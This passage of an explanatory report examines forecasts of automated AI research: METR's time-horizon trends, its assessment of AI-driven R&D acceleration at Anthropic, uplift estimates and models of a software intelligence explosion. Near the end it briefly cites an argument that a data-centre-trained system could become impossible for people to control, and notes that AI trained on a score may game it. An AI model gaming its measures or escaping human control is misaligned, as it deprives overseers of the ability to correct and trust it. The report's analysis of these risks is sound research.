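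The physicist also found the reasons for the curve weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that a person needs much less extra skill to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. This is plausible, but it does not explain why each doubling should be 10% easier. They also pointed to faster growth since 2024, but a shift to a faster exponential trend or a one-off gain from new training methods would look the same over such a short period. METR had found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date.

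In one test, the physicist fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. There were too few points to determine which curve was right, so the forecast depended on which formula the forecaster preferred.

The allowance for AI speeding up research had a separate problem. When run backwards, the formula implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The allowance also applied to every run, so even the runs labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially.

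Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the model's other method, which was meant to depend less on the horizon trend. It started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then added time for the skills the benchmark leaves out. But the code never used the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters entered the date by hand, and Jurkovic's most likely date was well before the range the curve gave. Lifland replied that the fit had informed their estimates.

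Lifland read the critique before publication and accepted several points, though he disagreed with its author about method. He agreed to drop one argument for the faster curve and explain where the RE-Bench dates came from. His revised model treated the 10% as uncertain. He also ran new simulations, which confirmed that a widely shared graph of the scenario's horizon trend did not represent the model. The AI Futures Project later replaced the whole model.

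That graph had already misled some readers. When GPT-5's 80% horizon came out at 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against the faster curve, because the graph showed four hours by the end of 2025. The result was evidence against the graph, but progress that year was close to a typical run of the model. This is only weak support for the curve, because curves that are close together for a year can be far apart by 2030.

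### From long tasks to automated research

We could not tell from even a perfect forecast of the horizon when AI will be able to run a research programme. METR's evidence is thinnest on the longest tasks, which matter most here. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in the range it considered relevant, few enough that one or two more successes would raise a model's horizon significantly. It added that many of these were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train for anyway. A model could therefore improve more on METR's tasks than at research in general.

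Some tenfold increases in task length are also harder for AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in that period may have overstated their progress. The similar difficulty of these shorter tasks cannot explain why horizons kept doubling quickly once they were longer than an hour.

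Very long tasks may be easier for AI than their length suggests. Cotra pointed out that several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but a month-long software project splits naturally into parts. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the parts. This would be a better reason than any fixed percentage speedup to expect later doublings in task length to come faster. Cotra doubted that dividing the work this way would fully succeed, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months.

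Research is also harder to score than most of METR's tasks. Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and much of mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where the result may take months and people may still disagree about whether the choice was good. METR had already found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that it scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

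The November update tested judgment more directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the results and thought much more work was needed.

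These two tasks are a small sample, but designing a good evaluation is close to the everyday work of AI research. Failing at it is more of an obstacle to building a Superhuman AI Researcher than an Automated Coder, because people can still choose the experiments for an Automated Coder. A forecaster could reasonably expect coding to follow METR's trend and full automation of research to come later.

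Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between tests and real work is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks and compared them with the same models' success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

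Some of this gap may come from how each side measures time. METR's testers start with no knowledge of the project, so a task that takes them a day might take an OpenAI engineer an hour. Naam also discusses the objections that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work are the right measure and grow as fast as METR's, dates based on the benchmark are roughly a year and a half too early. If they grow more slowly, as Naam believes, the delay is longer and keeps increasing.

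One way to avoid converting task lengths into research ability is to measure the pace of research itself, as METR did at Anthropic.

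## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. METR published the findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team concluded that the models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

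The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depend more on the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research than on any other figure. They also depend on what AI must be doing for researchers if that estimate is right, which is harder to establish.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

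Anthropic also shared scores for models it had not released and the date each became available to most employees, as Brinsa describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Outsiders normally learn of a model only at its release, when it may already be helping to build its successor. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main measurement that METR could publish uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the newest internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7, and that someone who saw only the public models could mistake the faster growth for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

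The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index of test results has no natural unit, so whether ten points represent as much progress near the top as near the bottom depends on how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. When METR varied its assumptions about this distribution and other matters, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure may be misleading.

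METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part at first, but guessed that AI was now responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

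The size of the acceleration is weak evidence of its cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. AI could do very little research then, so the pace of progress can evidently almost double for reasons other than AI doing research. The case that AI is the main cause this time therefore depends on METR's other evidence.

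Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

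There are still reasons to take METR's judgment seriously, since it controlled its own methods and conclusions and contradicted what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

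### Why doubling progress takes much faster researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers considerably more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra estimated how much more in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Researchers often measure AI capability as effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that achieves the same result with a third of the computation triples effective compute, so Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers". Since the two factors multiply, their growth rates add:

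growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

Cotra assumed that training compute kept growing at its old rate, as METR's findings suggest, so all the extra progress had to come from algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra thought 2.5 to 3 times was reasonable, but widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it were both uncertain.

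The second step separates researchers from their experiments. To find a better algorithm, people must have ideas, write code and run tests, and the tests need computing power. Cotra used the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

The equal exponents give labour and experiment compute equal weight. If experiment compute stays on its usual trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Ryan Greenblatt's version, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, gives labour slightly more weight, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, which noticeably changes the result.

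| Required speed-up in algorithmic progress | Required labour uplift, equal exponents | Required labour uplift, Greenblatt's exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.5 times |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 7.4 times |

The third step accounts for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Anthropic used to compensate by hiring people and buying chips. But faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of people still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

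Suppose that research effort had to grow by 50% a year to keep up the old pace, and that algorithms have now improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. The effort needed to find the next improvement has then risen by a factor of 1.66, as much as it used to rise in fifteen months. Ordinary growth has increased effort by a factor of only 1.22, so AI must make up the remaining factor of 1.36. Under the formula with equal exponents, that requires 1.36², or about 1.8, times as much labour, which raises the required uplift from 6.3 to about 11.5.

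Cotra's own estimate was about 10, with a great deal of uncertainty. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a much larger effect than having ten times as many researchers, since people in a large team duplicate work and wait for each other. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up no matter how many people it hired.

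This estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees reported in informal Slack emoji polls in October. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in May, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions, and partly because people find it hard to judge such speedups accurately.

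Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, used data on code output to estimate a much smaller uplift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. A Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

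This result depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other kinds of work, normally a weak point of such models. It is more sensitive to the quality of the code. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the rough central estimate from an earlier METR experiment, the real increase in code is only about 4.4-fold. With that smaller increase, a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives an uplift of roughly 1.8 to 2.1, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5.

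Kwa and Cotra could both be right, since Kwa's estimate covers only coding and an earlier part of the year. But uplift would then have had to quadruple within months, unless AI also helped greatly with everything else researchers do.

### How the study led to a 2027 forecast

To use METR's study in a forecast, the AI Futures Project needed to estimate how much AI speeds up overall progress by doing research. Lifland and colleagues put this AI-attributable acceleration at 1.7 times the historical pace. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's benchmark estimate to AI gives about the same figure, 1.72.

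They then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
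| Use a simple takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

Two rows contain a pair of dates because the result depends on a further choice. For research taste, it is whether to allow for uncertainty in the other numbers. For uplift per index point, the later date assumes that the staff polls are accurate, and the earlier date assumes that AI had automated nothing important twelve months before. In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives within about a year if better algorithms alone can drive a runaway takeoff, so a SAR would have to come before that.

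The last row needs some explanation. In the AI Futures Model, more effective compute improves AI's coding ability and research taste. Automating coding lets a company run more experiments with the computing power it has, while better research taste makes each experiment more useful. Both lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute again.

As in the group's earlier model, each run uses different values for the uncertain numbers. The forecasters normally use all the runs, but after METR's study they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in these runs was February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line forecast because the model includes the further acceleration that automation would cause, and because in the typical run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in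 September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because in most of the runs they had kept, the speedup took less than six months to grow from 1.2 to 1.7.

February 2027 is probably too early. Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November, so the filter relied on a small and unusual part of the model's output. A result this surprising could mean that progress is that fast or that METR's estimate is too high. Averaging over the range that METR considered plausible, with more weight on values that were more probable under the model, would produce a later date.

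The typical run also conflicts with direct evidence about research taste. Newsroom America reported that AI designed evaluations for METR's researchers in November, and that the researchers found none of them useful. A median researcher would presumably have designed at least one useful evaluation. Lifland and colleagues wrote only that a SAR would likely arrive sometime in 2027, and did not adopt the February date.

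The agreement among the other methods is weaker support than five independent estimates would be, because most of them use METR's acceleration, Anthropic's staff polls or Anthropic's figures on automation. An error in any of these would shift several of the dates in the same direction. The commentator Benjamin Todd also extrapolated Anthropic's automation data, and projected that AI would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research would be close to fully automated by the end of the year. His projection relies on the same graph, so it cannot confirm the underlying data.

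Close followers of the subject disagreed about how much METR's result should change their views. Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Forecasters in METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely even when asked to assume that AI outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects. Their median probability was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Mowshowitz was surprised that people found METR's result surprising, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

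Progress that has followed a straight line or a feedback loop can also run into obstacles that past data do not reveal. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding Anthropic back. This finding matters a great deal for whether the acceleration will continue, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

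### Whether computing power explains the acceleration

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's conclusions, then changed position within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that AI's share of the acceleration was probably much smaller than 80%. One of the objections, that automated research might not lead to superintelligence, concerns what happens after a SAR, while the others are about the acceleration itself.

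METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. Cotra's arithmetic assumes experiment compute stayed on trend. Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly did not, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual experiment compute makes algorithmic progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. Overall progress becomes about 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives researchers no additional help.

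Later that month, Tadepalli calculated in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that if experiment compute had grown in proportion to AI uplift, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below 50%. The same assumption makes the required uplift much more believable. Suppose algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress. If experiment compute stays on trend, Greenblatt's exponents require a labour uplift of 5.3. If labour and experiment compute rise together, each needs to rise only 2.5-fold, ignoring diminishing returns, which matches Kwa's central estimate from the data on code.

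Part of this dispute is about what it means for AI to cause an acceleration. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them faster, one could fairly credit AI with both the faster researchers and the extra chips. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a better model can speed up researchers as soon as they start using it, whereas extra chips cost money and take time to install. An acceleration that needs ever more chips would therefore compound more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects.

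Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its experiment compute has grown. Until it does, Tadepalli's argument rests on what a sensible company would do, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how far above trend it went.

### Whether researchers are really seven times faster

Tadepalli also objects that the uplift needed to explain METR's result has implausible consequences. The earlier explainer used a sevenfold labour uplift, which is lower than both Cotra's estimate and the staff polls. Tadepalli later calculated that if the figure were right, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers or lose 91% of its experiment compute than give up frontier AI.

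These percentages follow from fairly ordinary assumptions. If a team's effective speed rises with the square root of its size, a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to having 49 times as many people, so a company could lose all but one in 49 of its staff and still work as fast as it did without AI. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold labour uplift is also equivalent to about 11 times as much experiment compute, so the company could instead give up about ten-elevenths of its compute. Tadepalli suspects that few Anthropic researchers would agree to either exchange, and thinks that people may say "12 times" without meaning that they are 1,100% more productive.

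OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

That figure understates AI's total effect because researchers compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an already useful model from December 2025, rather than with working unaided. However, METR's baseline period ended only two months before GPT-5.2 came out, so the comparison is close to the right one for explaining what has changed since the baseline. Even if GPT-5.2 itself had sped people up by another 1.3 times, the total speedup would be only about 1.7 times.

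OpenAI's researchers may also get less from AI than Anthropic's do, and their answers are as hypothetical as those in the Slack polls. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much. An uplift of 1.3 would also leave much of METR's result unexplained. In Greenblatt's model, a labour uplift of 1.3 together with twice the usual experiment compute makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well short of a doubling. Progress would double with so little uplift only if experiment compute were more than five times its trend level, so anyone who accepts the OpenAI figure for Anthropic should probably also believe that METR overestimated the acceleration.

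The remaining objection is that Google DeepMind, which had weaker models, should have fallen further behind if better internal models had given Anthropic and OpenAI a large and growing advantage in research. Many people, including Tadepalli, thought it had done so by mid-2026. Then the Gemini 4 models did very well on benchmarks in October and November, while DeepMind's published results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

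Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind, since the gap between unreleased models could be wider than the gap between public ones. DeepMind could also have caught up by using more computing power or adopting others' ideas. Its comeback is therefore stronger evidence that rivals can close a lead than that Anthropic's uplift is not large. It does fit Tadepalli's view that AI help does not yet decide which company is ahead.

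### Experiments that measure uplift directly

A randomised experiment avoids much of this arithmetic, because researchers can assign AI tools to some people or tasks and compare the results. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. AI made them about 20% slower, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models were far weaker then than they are now, so the slowdown helps little in estimating current uplift. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with staff polls.

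METR began a second trial in August 2025, but the results were unreliable. As Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not properly measure how long developers worked when they ran several AI agents at once.

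In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud solved the first of these problems by giving everyone AI. They randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

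This pilot used a single task that suits AI well, because a computer can measure exactly how long a program takes to run. The pilot also measured only the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. For Fable 5 to make people ten times as fast as they would be without AI, Opus 4.6 would already have had to make them about 5.5 times as fast. The pilot does not rule that out, but it suggests that a few months of model development can substantially increase how much AI speeds up at least some research work.

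METR's participants could decide what to try and notice when the AI had gone wrong, so the pilot does not test whether AI can do research without people. METR thought poorly of the evaluations that AI designed in November, which suggests that AI still lacks some of the judgment needed to work alone. METR also observed that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers there described "signs of life". A company can get a large uplift from AI that still needs human direction, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without it. Forecasts that extend the uplift trend to 2027 assume that AI will acquire the missing judgment about as fast as it has become more useful to the people who now supply that judgment.

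## From automated research to superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement can work through software alone, as better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. If this loop speeds up progress dramatically while computing power stays roughly fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that software deserves attention first because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to manufacture and install.

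The potential workforce of AI researchers is very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. On one set of research tasks, AI models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million full-time researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count per researcher is off by a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models and that OpenAI would stop serving customers.

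Replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers would speed up research, but whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be the amount of research that AI can do with each unit of computing power, and let *C* be all the research effort so far. In its simplest form, a common economic model of innovation implies

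*A* ∝ *C*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the return to research effort, the number of times *A* doubles when *C* doubles once. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the AI workforce grows in proportion to *A*, so it is 2^*r* times as large after one doubling of *C*. The next doubling of *C* requires twice as much work, so it takes 2/2^*r*, or 2^(1−*r*), times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

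The table runs five rounds for two values of *r*, assuming that the first takes a year.

| Doubling of total effort | Duration, *r* = 1.2 | Workforce afterwards | Duration, *r* = 0.7 | Workforce afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 2.3 times | 12.0 months | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 10.4 months | 5.3 times | 14.8 months | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 9.1 months | 12 times | 18.2 months | 4.3 times |
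| 4 | 7.9 months | 28 times | 22.4 months | 7.0 times |
| 5 | 6.9 months | 64 times | 27.6 months | 11 times |

With a return of 0.7, AI keeps improving, but each round of improvement takes longer than the last. With a return of 1.2, the rounds get shorter, but five of them still take almost four years. A return slightly above 1 is therefore enough for progress to accelerate, but not enough for an explosion within months.

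Chan and colleagues calculate a much faster acceleration. They use a return of about 1.4 and assume that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, as it has recently. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as it is today.

The 17-month figure also depends on how much a larger workforce speeds up research at any given moment. The calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^1.4, or 2.6, times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the same paper's warning that researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubles the speed, and *r* stays the same, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. If doubling the workforce makes progress only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as fast, the acceleration takes 44 months. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's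 pace and leaves out any initial jump when millions of AI researchers start work.

### Estimates of the return

Much of the work on *r* comes from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who also co-wrote the Chan paper. In 2025, Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4, based on how fast software had improved in several fields. Davidson and Houlden later used data on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill made separate estimates for vision and language models, while Ege Erdil and colleagues had already studied computer chess. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these figures with a new estimate.

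| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

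Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. The underlying data are also poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) call their measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect. For example, they counted the authors who had published in each field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

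Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress that these studies attribute to research may have come from more chips, or from algorithms that are only useful with more chips. The return to research would then be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

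Forethought's forecast of an explosion's size and speed adds more uncertain numbers to these. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The commenter accepted that crude estimates can be useful, but worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. This is a fair warning about the forecast's dates, but it matters less for the claim that an explosion is possible, which needs only a return that could plausibly exceed 1.

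Chan and colleagues point out that even if the return *r* is high at first, it must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

### Why more copies may not be enough

In a model with a single *r*, more researchers can substitute for better ones. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

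An intelligence explosion needs both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less computing power, but people still limit the pace of research because they have to do the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks, and its AI workforce does not grow.

Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by comparing growth rates. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms gives a return of 1.07. The efficiency figure pools four sources, but only one measures the cost of running models, as the theory requires. That source alone would give a return of about 1.36, but it covers few models and a short period.

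To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the distribution of task lengths in METR's test set. By this measure, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do half of the research, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and a second to 8%. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. This assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. METR's finding that AI designed no useful evaluations is a reason to doubt that length matters so much more than judgment.

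When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. That figure depends on how wide Tadepalli made each range, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The ranking of the two returns is more robust, since the return for efficiency was lower in 80% of the draws. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on all the other inputs combined. AI companies could supply much of that data, but the model would still leave out the computing power that experiments need.

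The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed two researchers together in November who disagree mainly about how far to trust such estimates. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for a long-running software loop is too weak to be confident in it and gives it a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both imagine the same process, in which AI uses a fixed pool of chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that years of progress take months, so they disagree largely about whether something would interrupt it.

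### Computing power for experiments

A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a growing AI workforce could sustain progress without more chips.

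The result reverses if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but they also let the company train a more advanced model on the same chips, and an informative test of that model is correspondingly larger. The company can therefore run only about as many full-scale tests each month as before, even with a thousand times as many researchers.

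A common reply is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. They already predict how large models will perform by extrapolating from much smaller ones, and better AI researchers might extrapolate further. This will work better for some ideas than for others. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brings large gains with plenty of computing power but fairly small ones with little, so a company that relied on small tests might have undervalued it.

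Long training runs could also slow the loop, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again. Neither problem rules out an explosion on present evidence, but together they make a tenfold acceleration less likely than one would expect from estimates of *r* alone.

### Data from outside AI research

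AI could become superhuman at AI research and still be mediocre at much else. Tadepalli argues that METR's study of Anthropic does not cover the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. People with long timelines often expect that step to need data from other fields, which AI cannot produce by thinking harder about algorithms. A model can check a proof or run a program thousands of times a day, but a biological experiment may take weeks to produce a result.

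Kokotajlo expects a faster path. Current AI needs far more examples than people do to learn a task, but he thinks this weakness would largely disappear once AI had automated research and progress had accelerated. An AI that learned a new job as quickly as a person would not need a huge collection of examples of that job.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) offers some evidence about where better data come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic examples, which an AI researcher could do without expertise in the subjects the text covers.

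The study supports Patel's view for general training on text. It is weaker evidence about skills that people rarely write down, or about the expert demonstrations that AI companies have also relied on. The results can be uneven, and Patel's example is that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but cannot replace his video editor. He expects faster AI research to bring as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That would probably produce a much better video editor, but not necessarily a system that exceeds top experts at everything.

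Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argued in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be capable enough to leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, a shortage of outside data could delay TED-AI much more than it delays the danger.

### Research whose success is hard to check

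Training works best where a computer can score the result. Patel argues that AI research can be scored this way, because one of its basic measures is how accurately a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers could also use tests that do not depend on any particular AI design, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

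Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that choosing the measure is most of the work. When developers train an AI to raise a score, it may do so without gaining the ability they wanted. Turning a vague goal such as good judgment into a test that is hard to game takes data, custom practice tasks and expensive repairs later.

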